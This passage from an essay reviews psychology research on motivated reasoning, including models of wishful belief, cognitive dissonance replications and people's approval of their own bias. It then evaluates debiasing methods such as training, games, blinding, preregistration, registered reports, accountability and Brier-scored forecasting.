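However, we can decide afterwards which mistake a person feared more. If the husband had trusted his wife despite strong evidence against her, we could say that he feared losing his marriage more than being fooled. To test the account, researchers have to vary how bad each mistake would be.

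In 2009, Adam Harris and colleagues gave participants a story about an orchard where some of the apples were deadly. A child often ate apples there, although his father had told him not to. Participants estimated the chance that the child would pick a poisonous one. In one version, the father could do nothing to stop him. In the other, the father could put up a fence after hearing the participant's estimate. People gave higher estimates when the father could act, though the apples were the same in both versions.

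Rigoli suggests that such effects may be the most compelling evidence that motives shape belief. However, someone who wants the fence built has a reason to exaggerate the danger to the father without believing the higher number. The experiment shows that how harmful a mistake would be affects the probability people report, which is weaker evidence about what they believe.

Rigoli builds the account into a mathematical model with two unconscious steps. A person first uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each claim is. They then consciously believe whichever claim has the higher expected value:

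**value of believing a claim = (probability it is true × value of believing it if true) + (probability it is false × value of believing it if false)**

In Rigoli's example, a person unconsciously gives climate change a 20% chance of being real. Believing in it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If believing that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will believe that it is real, despite the low probability. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. Pascal recommended choosing beliefs this way, while Rigoli thinks people may already do so without knowing it.

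Unusually, the model predicts that wanting an *outcome* should not bias anyone. Mayraz's Farmers earned more from a high wheat price whatever they believed, so the money gave them no reason to believe the price would be high. Rigoli considers this prediction an advantage, because studies of optimism have had mixed results. But the model then needs an addition to explain why the Farmers predicted higher prices than the Bakers, or why people underreported the patterns that could bring a shock. Researchers could count the comfort of believing good news as one of the values, but with additions like that, the model could fit almost any result unless they measured the values beforehand.

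The model also seems to imply that someone would believe Vladimir Putin is president of the United States if they expected a billion dollars for believing it. Rigoli replies that the value of money levels off, so even a huge payment has a limited effect. That solves the problem only if the limit is lower than the value of being right. Rigoli measures confidence by the difference in expected value, which is 1.6 in the climate example. This has the odd result that if everything at stake became twice as valuable, the person would become twice as confident without learning anything new.

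A lower threshold of evidence for welcome claims may also be only part of the explanation. Strueder and Park's *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* analysed predictions with a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. Participants needed less evidence to predict an outcome they wanted, as the cost-of-mistakes account would suggest. But they were also more inclined to interpret the evidence itself as favouring that outcome, which a lower threshold doesn't explain.

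### Treating feelings as evidence

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinking can follow Bayes' rule exactly. In their theory, people who adopt a goal get information that others lack, because they experience how pursuing it makes them feel. What matters is the *affective prediction error*, the difference between how someone feels and how they expected to feel. This difference tends to favour the conclusion that suits the goal.

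Suppose a lawyer agrees to defend a man and thinks there is a 50% chance that he is innocent. She then feels better about the case than she expected to. If she thinks this feeling is twice as likely when a client is innocent, her odds should double, and she should now put the chance at 67%. A prosecutor who also starts at 50% and feels unexpectedly good about accusing the man could reason the same way and put the chance of innocence at 33%. Both read the same file, and both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

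But if the lawyer would have felt just as good about defending a guilty man, her feeling is no evidence of innocence, and its true likelihood ratio is 1. She calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that her feeling was evidence. Melnikoff and Strohminger's argument shows that people can think wishfully without breaking Bayes' rule, though this doesn't make the resulting beliefs any more accurate.

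The theory predicts that bias depends on how surprising people's feelings are, not only on how much they want something. Melnikoff and Strohminger reported five experiments in which these surprises, called affective prediction errors, moved beliefs in the direction people wanted. The theory also seems to imply that the bias should fade once people learn how pursuing a goal usually feels. That is hard to reconcile with the experienced debaters who still came to believe in the sides they had to argue, unless each new motion brought new surprises.

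Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to reproduce the results from the original data and succeeded only in part:

- **Experiments 1 and 2:** They reproduced the reported results in full, but had to rewrite some of the analysis code because the published version seemed incomplete.
- **Experiment 3:** They reproduced part of the findings.
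- **Experiment 4:** They found no data or code. The folder labelled "Experiment 4" appeared to contain material from Experiment 5.
- **Experiment 5:** They reproduced part of the findings, but lacked the information they needed for the more complex analyses.

The results of the first three experiments also held when Borghi and Shankar added back people who had failed attention checks. Everything they could check supported the original report. The missing files are not evidence that any finding is wrong, but nobody can fully verify the fourth and fifth experiments without them.

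### The discomfort of inconsistency

According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with one another or with what they have done, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing their minds. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, people who were paid $1 to praise a dull task later rated it as more enjoyable than people who were paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to say something untrue, while the people paid $1 had to find another justification.

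Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some that they were free to refuse and instructing others to write. Someone who had no choice can blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts that people who choose to write will change their opinions more. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, but with only ten people in each group.

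In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of the experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Most laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider.

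| Average answers | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to write | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

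Choice made no detectable difference to students' opinions, even though students who were free to refuse felt freer. Arguing for the policy raised support slightly, by about half a point more than writing about something else did. Support in the third group probably rose partly because it started at about 1.6 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it had little room to fall.

Students who argued against their own opinion felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, as the theory predicts. But discomfort didn't seem to cause their change of opinion. Among those who were free to refuse to write the essay, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to higher fees. Perhaps the students who most disliked higher fees found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they acknowledge that students may simply have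 persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024) and found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they said they had felt free to refuse.

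Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which people told to write had felt even freer, yet the researchers had interpreted the results as supporting the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write the essay and also been less likely to change their minds. Among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer supported the policy less, which dissonance doesn't explain.

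Critics also suggested that students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, or that a short task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that the pandemic should then also have removed the effect of arguing for the policy. They added that if a short task is enough to prevent dissonance, dissonance should rarely occur in everyday life, since people are nearly always doing something beforehand.

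The earlier evidence was also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 studies that used this method. Excluding their own replication, the median study had 13.5 people per group, and none had more than 70. A study would need 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. With 14 per group, the chance is only about one in five, so a long record of positive results probably means that many negative ones went unpublished.

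Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method, so they don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory. But that method was among the most widely used, and the part of the prediction that distinguished dissonance from ordinary self-persuasion failed. They did find a small effect of arguing for a position, which could arise because people think mainly about the reasons on one side.

### Knowing about the bias and approving of it

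Kunda and many later psychologists assumed that people disapprove of motivated reasoning and so can do it only without noticing, but some people seem to notice that they do it and not mind.

In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked 122 Americans about nine topics, including whether God exists and whether genetically modified food is safe. In a second study, they asked another 225 people about different beliefs. In both studies, people were more inclined to hold a belief, and to feel justified in holding it, if they considered it morally good, even after the researchers accounted for how much evidence people thought they had. Some said they held beliefs they lacked evidence for.

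That analysis depends on how well people can report their evidence, because someone who underrates it may seem to believe for moral reasons when they don't. In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave people a moral reason to favour a conclusion, such as avoiding a disrespectful belief. People recognised that morality had influenced their judgement but still considered their reasoning ideal. They also didn't show the usual *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself.

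In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) found that many people approve of letting moral, social and emotional goals influence their factual beliefs, with moral goals getting the most support. When people received feedback about themselves, only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. But with a moral motive, even people who said that only evidence should count were more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence if it supported the conclusion they preferred.

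Some people may have noticed that they believe comforting things and only then decided that this is acceptable, so approval may not be what makes people biased. Even so, pointing out a bias is unlikely to change the minds of people who already know about it and approve of it.

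## Teaching people to reason with less bias

Most training against bias is based on the assumption that people want to be right and need better methods. It helps a little on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that could be combined, trained students showed less bias than untrained ones, by 0.26 standard deviations. If we picked one student from each group at random, the trained one would show less bias about 57% of the time (margin of error 54% to 61%), compared with 50% if the training did nothing.

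The true figure may be lower. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, and saw some risk that weak results had gone unpublished. They also left open whether students reason better outside the classroom. The average doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and researchers often set a low standard for what counts as lasting. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a 2021 review, required a follow-up of only two weeks.

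Confirmation bias hardly changed. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the researchers write that students can understand this bias and still look for evidence that they are right. Overconfidence fell more, at least when students got good feedback. Swaryandini suggests in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that people stay overconfident because nobody tells them when they are wrong. If a repair takes longer than the weekend someone planned for, they learn that their estimate was wrong. Reading only one side of an argument doesn't give them that kind of feedback.

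These trials mostly concern errors that people can make without wanting any particular answer. They are therefore only indirect evidence about motivated reasoning.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston proposed that people are often biased because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current view. In one experiment, people judged new evidence on a social issue, much as in the 1979 capital punishment study. The researchers asked some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more.

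A second experiment gave the same result when people tested an impression of someone's personality. To find out whether a stranger is outgoing, people tend to ask about parties and friends, though they could also ask about evenings spent happily alone.

Asking people to be fair probably failed because most people think they already are. Taber and Lodge's participants also favoured their own side after being asked to set their feelings aside. Considering the opposite gives people something specific to do. A wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain the result, because the request for fairness made the researchers' wishes more obvious.

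Neither experiment isolated the effect of wanting a claim to be true. The first tested prior beliefs that people probably also wanted to be true, and the second tested first impressions, where people had little reason to prefer either answer.

The instruction can also lead people to overcorrect. Maria doubts the herbal tea, so she can reasonably trust a study less when its result surprises her. She should apply the question to how much the study changes her odds about the tea, which is by a factor of nine whichever way it comes out.

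According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review, many laboratory studies of students have found that considering the opposite reduces confirmation bias, overconfidence and hindsight bias. But *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) was less encouraging. This registered report, which the journal agreed to publish before anyone knew the results, compared three techniques with a control group: considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and appealing to social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of.

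People in the control group preferred to read material from their own side (*selective exposure*) and also showed biased assimilation. The appeal to social norms reduced selective exposure, but there was little evidence that the other two techniques did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation, although Lord and colleagues had reported reducing it in 1984. The techniques may still have a small effect that the study missed.

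Social norms might work where explanations fail because some people know they are biased and don't mind, but may still care what others think of them. However, they could also read the other side's articles to seem open-minded, then judge them as harshly as before. The study concerned ideological views, so its results again don't separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs.

### Warning people about their own bias

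Diogo Ferrari tested a warning about party loyalty in another registered report, the University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?* In the experiment, 798 American adults gave their views on eight policies. Some learned which party supported each policy. Some also read a warning that parties sometimes back policies their own voters might reject if they thought about them more carefully.

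Republicans were more likely to support a policy when they learned that their party supported it, but the warning reduced this effect by 13.8 percentage points. Among Democrats the reduction was 6 points, and the evidence for it was weaker. The warning made no significant difference in some other conditions. In the abstract, which Lewis (2025) reprints in *Changing Parties*, Ferrari claims an effect only "in some cases".

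The warning may have worked without making anyone's reasoning less wishful, because it gave people information as well as advice. Suppose a voter is 50% sure that a policy is good, and her party's endorsement would normally double her odds, taking her to 67%. If she learns that endorsements are a poorer guide than she thought, she might multiply her odds by only 1.5 and end at 60%. This could happen even if she had never wanted to agree with her party. People who read the warning did become less confident that they could tell what a policy was about from who supported it. The questions also had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the warning made anyone's judgement more accurate.

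Warning people about bias works only if they think the warning applies to them, and the bias blind spot makes them less likely to think so. People tend to judge whether others are biased by what they do, but look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, and find none.

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, measured both this blind spot and confirmation bias. They trained 71 people who assess national risks for a European country and 118 master's students. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a lecture and a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

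Before and after the training, participants solved versions of Wason's card puzzle and problems about finding a cause. In a typical causal problem, someone bakes a cake with three substitutions, such as honey for sugar, and it turns out well. The right way to test whether the honey was responsible is to switch back to sugar and keep everything else the same, but people often want to keep the honey and change something else. People have little reason to want a particular answer to these problems, so the study tested ordinary reasoning errors rather than motivated ones.

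The analysts and the students both showed less confirmation bias after the training, but on average the analysts still gave a biased answer more than 35% of the time, and the students more than 45%. No untrained group took the tests twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants who already knew about cognitive biases had not done significantly better on the first test.

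The blind spot also shrank a little. But among the 116 students who completed both tests, becoming more willing to admit bias was almost completely unrelated to becoming less biased. The correlation was also close to zero among the analysts, though their 56 complete responses may have been too few to detect a modest one. Someone who readily admits to being biased may therefore be no less biased than someone who denies it.

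### Games that let people make the mistake first

Researchers have reported larger improvements from training in which people make a biased decision and then learn what was wrong with it. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared two computer games with two instructional videos. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each level, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

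In the first experiment, 243 people completed the training and the same-day tests, and 196 of them took another test two months later. The second experiment covered different biases, with 238 people and a follow-up after three months.

| Reduction in bias, in standard deviations | Game, same day | Game, 2–3 months later | Video, same day | Video, 2–3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
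| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Judging probability by resemblance, as with Linda | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These figures aren't comparable with the meta-analysis's average of 0.26, which comes from comparing trained students with untrained ones. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so they measured how much people improved on their first scores, and people may do better on a second test even without training. The comparison between game and video is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. The first game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, though it took about twice as long.

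Being better at recognising biases did not mean being better at avoiding them. Immediately after the first experiment's training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases, compared with 59 for those who had played the game. Yet the players' own answers were less biased.

The players also seem to have learned more than the answers to particular puzzles, because they improved on three kinds of confirmation bias problem the game hadn't taught as well as the three it had. The improvement was still there two months later. Dunbar and Schuetzler (2017) found that a training game worked better than a professional video, and that longer and repeated play helped. All these games dealt with general errors of reasoning, and none of the results shows that players became less inclined to believe what they wanted to be true.

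### A test that students didn't know about

People might reason carefully only when they know that someone is testing them for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this problem in a study of 290 business students in Paris. The students played the missing-neighbour game at some point over a few weeks. They also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, with no sign that it was related to the game.

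In the case, each student runs a motor racing team and has to decide whether to race despite the risk of an expensive engine failure. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and no pattern stands out. A second chart shows the races without failures. Students must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72% of students who hadn't yet played the game chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The published abstract correctly gives this as a 19% relative reduction, while an earlier version of the paper gives 29%.

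The students chose their own training dates, so better reasoners may have signed up earlier. Trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game itself could have caused that. The difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores. It was larger among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. In this group, 48% of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not. Students with such similar dates probably differed less in other ways.

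The game may instead have just made students more cautious. Withdrawing from the race was the right answer, so more timid students would have looked like better reasoners. Trained students were in fact less confident in their decisions. Their written explanations suggest that they had tested their ideas better, but good results on a second version of the case, in which racing was the right choice, would be more convincing.

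The study is good evidence that training can affect a decision when nobody mentions bias. But it measured how students tested an idea that the case had made attractive, and they had no real money or engine to lose. It therefore provides little evidence about how training would affect someone who badly wants to race.

### A semester of critical thinking

The largest and longest-lasting effects come from a university course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The course taught students five rules, such as ignoring money or time they can't get back and not inferring a cause from a correlation alone.

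The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For example, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students had agreed that this was a mistake, they spent the rest of the semester applying the rule to harder cases. When they failed to apply it, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

Bishop and colleagues tested the students by giving them facts and a conclusion, then asking how strong a reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one question, Moldova passed a law against crime, and crime fell by 3% over the next two years. Students had to judge whether this showed the law had worked. Low ratings were correct on the questions for all five errors in the table.

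| Average rating | Trained, end of course | Others, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Expecting extreme results to continue | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Counting costs already lost | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
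| Expecting luck to even out | 2.15 | 2.66 | 1.86 | 2.52 |

At the end of the course, the effects on the first four errors ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations. The course had no clear effect on the fifth, which few students made to begin with. Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the students who also took the later test, but those figures combine all three rounds of testing. On the later test alone, the average ratings imply a gap of only about 0.6 standard deviations for the error of expecting extreme results to continue, and larger gaps for the other three.

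Bishop and colleagues also included two arguments that gave good reasons for their conclusions. Trained students rated these nearly as highly at the end of the course as at the start, so they had not simply learned to reject every argument.

It is less certain that the improvement lasted than that it occurred initially. Only 94 students took the final test, 28 of them from the critical thinking classes, and those still interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The test used new questions in the same format, with only one for each error. Students had also chosen their own courses, though the two groups started with similar scores.

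*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* provides further evidence that such lessons can last. High school students learned to avoid seeing causes where there were none, and they still showed a benefit six months later on a different kind of task.

### Skill without even-handedness

Few American students care whether a crime law worked in Moldova, so the course reduced plain reasoning errors, but it is uncertain whether students would apply the rules equally to conclusions they like and dislike. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a student who knows the rule about correlations but doesn't see that it applies to capital punishment, and so settles that question by ideology.

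Better skills could even make someone's conclusions more lopsided. The earlier reader has ten studies on each side, and she checks all six flawed studies against her view but only two of the six that support it. If, before training, she notices half the flaws in the studies she checks, she rejects three opposing studies and one supporting study, which leaves nine for her view and seven against. After training she notices every flaw in the studies she checks, which leaves eight for and four against. If she had checked all the flawed studies on both sides, she would have four left on each.

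This case is hypothetical, but it fits some of the evidence. Students in the card experiments reasoned better about rules they wanted to reject. In the news quiz by Cefala and colleagues, people with better reasoning skills got more answers right but favoured welcome answers about as much as everyone else. Training may still help if it teaches people to check both sides, which is the aim of considering the opposite.

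To test whether training reduces motivated reasoning, researchers could ask trained and untrained people to rate the same flawed argument, with a conclusion that some welcome and others don't. If the training works, people who welcome the conclusion and people who don't should both give lower ratings, and the gap between their ratings should narrow.

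## Procedures that keep preferences out of judgements

People who can't stop wanting a particular answer can still judge fairly if they commit to a standard before they know which answer it will favour. Without becoming any less hopeful, the woman with the blood test could have decided in advance to repeat it as readily after a clear result as after a bad one.

In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants judging applicants for jobs such as police chief tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications an applicant of the sex they preferred had. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to choose the criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

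| Procedure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Judging a method by its result | How people interpret the result once they see it |
| Preregistration | Choosing the hypothesis or analysis to suit the data | Which questions researchers ask, and how vaguely |
| Registered reports | Journals rejecting a study because of its result | Which studies authors submit |
| Accountability | One-sided thinking before a judgement | Pleasing the audience, or making excuses |
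| Scored forecasts | Gaining by reporting a probability one doesn't believe | Sincere wishful thinking |
| Adversarial collaboration | Designing a test that suits one side | Disagreement about what the result means |

It is unclear whether such procedures work better than training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments that tried to improve either the people making a decision or the way the decision was set up. None compared the two approaches directly. Most of the changes in set-up required a designer who already knew which option was less biased. Blinding doesn't require this knowledge, so it can help even when nobody knows the right answer.

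### Rating a study before seeing its result

Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, ran four experiments with 4,010 Americans. Participants read about a study's methods and rated them on points such as whether the sample was large enough. Half rated them before learning the result, and half afterwards. Liking the result couldn't affect the ratings of people who didn't yet know it, so their ratings show how people with similar views judge the methods alone.

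In one experiment, 912 people rated a study which concluded that capital punishment deters murder. These are the estimated ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Earlier belief that capital punishment deters crime | Rated before seeing the result | Rated after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Stronger than average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

People who didn't know the result gave the methods almost the same rating whatever they believed. Among those who knew it, the ratings of doubters and believers differed by 1.2 points, almost entirely because doubters who knew the result gave lower ratings than doubters who didn't. An experiment on trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing material, found a much smaller effect.

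The last experiment used a study of political bias whose result favoured either liberals or conservatives. Knowing an unwelcome result lowered liberals' ratings of the methods by 0.81 points and conservatives' by 0.59, but the gap between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Liberals rated the methods somewhat higher even before they knew the result, perhaps because they trusted science more. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because Celniker compared participants only with others of the same politics.

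*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) calls the effect in its experiments politically motivated reasoning. But Maria, who had no stake in herbal tea, could reasonably trust a study less because its result surprised her. Celniker replies that whether a sample is large enough doesn't depend on what the study finds. That is a good reply for readers who know how large a sample should be, but others might reasonably take an implausible result as a sign that the sample was too small. Support for capital punishment and belief that it works each had some separate influence on the ratings, but the two were so closely linked that most of the effect can't be attributed to either alone.

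Blinding also had less effect on people's final opinion of the study than on their ratings of its methods. After everyone had seen the result, supporters of capital punishment still found the study more credible than opponents did, though the link between support and credibility was less than half as strong among people who had rated the methods first. Some of the remaining difference may be reasonable, since a surprising result should be harder to believe. Celniker suggests that people who have just judged the methods fairly may also feel entitled to dismiss the result.

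An organisation can use blinding without knowing which way its judges are biased. Celniker notes that early experiments on hiring found a bias against women, while more recent replications found one against men. Hiding the applicant's sex would guard against either. But organisations may have to require blinding, because in a 2022 study that Celniker cites, people thought they should avoid information that could bias them, yet very few did so when given the chance.

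### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

Physicists sometimes blind themselves to their own results. Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman describe an early case in a 2005 review. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, which he had to calculate from the angle between two parts of his apparatus. He asked his machinist to set the angle at roughly 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Until then he couldn't tell whether his result agreed with anyone else's.

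Modern teams can get the same protection by having a computer add a secret number to their results. Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 100 and a team gets 104. The physicists look for mistakes, correct one that lowers the result to 101, and stop. Correcting a second mistake, which they never look for, would have raised it to 103. With a secret number added, they can't tell which corrections move the result towards 100, so they have to decide on other grounds when to stop looking.

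This method, called *blind analysis*, prevents the same error as the woman's rule for repeating her test. It doesn't help if the whole team shares a mistaken assumption about the apparatus. The team also has to decide beforehand what to do if someone notices a mistake after the secret number is revealed. Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis in 2015.

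### Committing to a plan before the data

Researchers can often analyse the same data in several defensible ways. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tries five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will seem to show an effect is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the data. Researchers can still try other analyses, but readers can see which one they planned.

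Preregistration doesn't stop journals from rejecting dull results. *Registered reports* address this by having journals decide whether to publish a study before its results are known. Reviewers first assess the question and the methods, as Chambers and Tzavella explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (2022). If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. When the results arrive, reviewers may not reopen the debate about the methods. A parapsychology journal used a version of this system from 1976, decades before mainstream journals adopted it.

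Results support the hypothesis far less often in registered reports than in ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found support for it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Part of this gap could come from who uses the format and what they study. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, because the journal will publish the results even if the idea fails. Careful researchers may also prefer the format, and they might have reported more failures in any format.

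However, these differences can't easily explain a 96% success rate. Psychologists commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies that met this target would support only about 80% of them. Either the ordinary studies were unusually good at detecting effects, or many failures went unpublished or became successes during the analysis. The record of failed replications makes the second explanation more likely.

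O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. On average, the registered reports at least partly supported 46% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% for the ordinary papers. The matching removes differences between journals but not between the authors who chose each format. Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing both kinds of paper by the same authors and rating how plausible the hypotheses were.

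O'Mahony also found that the hypotheses in registered reports were no easier to identify than those in ordinary papers. This matters because a researcher who predicts only that a treatment will "affect wellbeing" can follow a registered plan exactly and still claim success after many different results.

Journalists could also choose studies before seeing the results. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (2026), 413 journalists, journalism academics and graduate students read summaries of real psychology studies, either with or without the results. Those who didn't see the results showed less preference for studies that supported their beliefs, but the effect was small, and even those who saw the results had no clear preference for such studies. Both groups were more interested in studies that had replicated, although nobody told them which ones had. This is evidence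 against the idea that journalists are drawn to the weakest findings, at least in this sample, which was mostly academics.

### Having to justify a judgement

People who must explain a judgement may think harder about it, or they may only prepare a better defence. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision.

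Without these conditions, people have easier ways to satisfy an audience. In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on political issues. Those who knew the audience's opinion shifted their views towards it. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, considered more sides of the issue. But people who had already stated a view before learning they would have to justify it mostly thought of arguments in its favour. Timing mattered in the same way in Tetlock's simulated murder trial.

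A company that asks a manager to defend a failed product a year after its launch will probably hear excuses. It would do better to tell her at the start that a panel will ask how she weighed the evidence, and not to reveal the panel's opinion of the product. Asking about the reasoning is also safer than rewarding success alone. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people who expected others to judge how they made their decision were less inclined to put more money into a failing investment.

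Careful thinking doesn't help people who are using the wrong information. In another 1989 study, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades. People who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details about the students, perhaps because they were trying to take everything into account.

### Scoring forecasts

Experts whose predictions fail can often say that they were nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Tetlock heard many such defences in his long study of political experts, published in 2005. Forecasters leave less room for these defences if they give a probability for a precisely defined event with a deadline.

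The usual penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared penalty for inaccurate probabilities that de Finetti studied. For someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is:

**expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²**

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Honesty therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, and scores with this property are called *proper*. Penalising the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome may seem just as fair, but it rewards exaggeration. Here are the expected penalties for someone who believes 60%:

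| Reported probability | Brier score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it can stop doing so if only first place wins a prize. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely may then have a better chance of winning by reporting 90%, because a cautious forecast rarely beats everyone else's.

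The score also can't correct a sincere mistake. A supporter who believes their team has an 80% chance will report 80%. If the true chance is 60%, they expect a penalty of 0.16 but will average 0.28 over many such games. The error will eventually show up in their scores, but they have to keep making forecasts and look at the scores to notice it. Money alone did little to correct the football fans' forecasts in earlier experiments.

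The best evidence on what improves forecasts comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events. One research group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training improved Brier scores, a measure of forecast error, by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that teams, whose members shared information and questioned one another's reasoning, did better than people working alone. The project also put its most accurate forecasters in elite teams, which continued to do very well.

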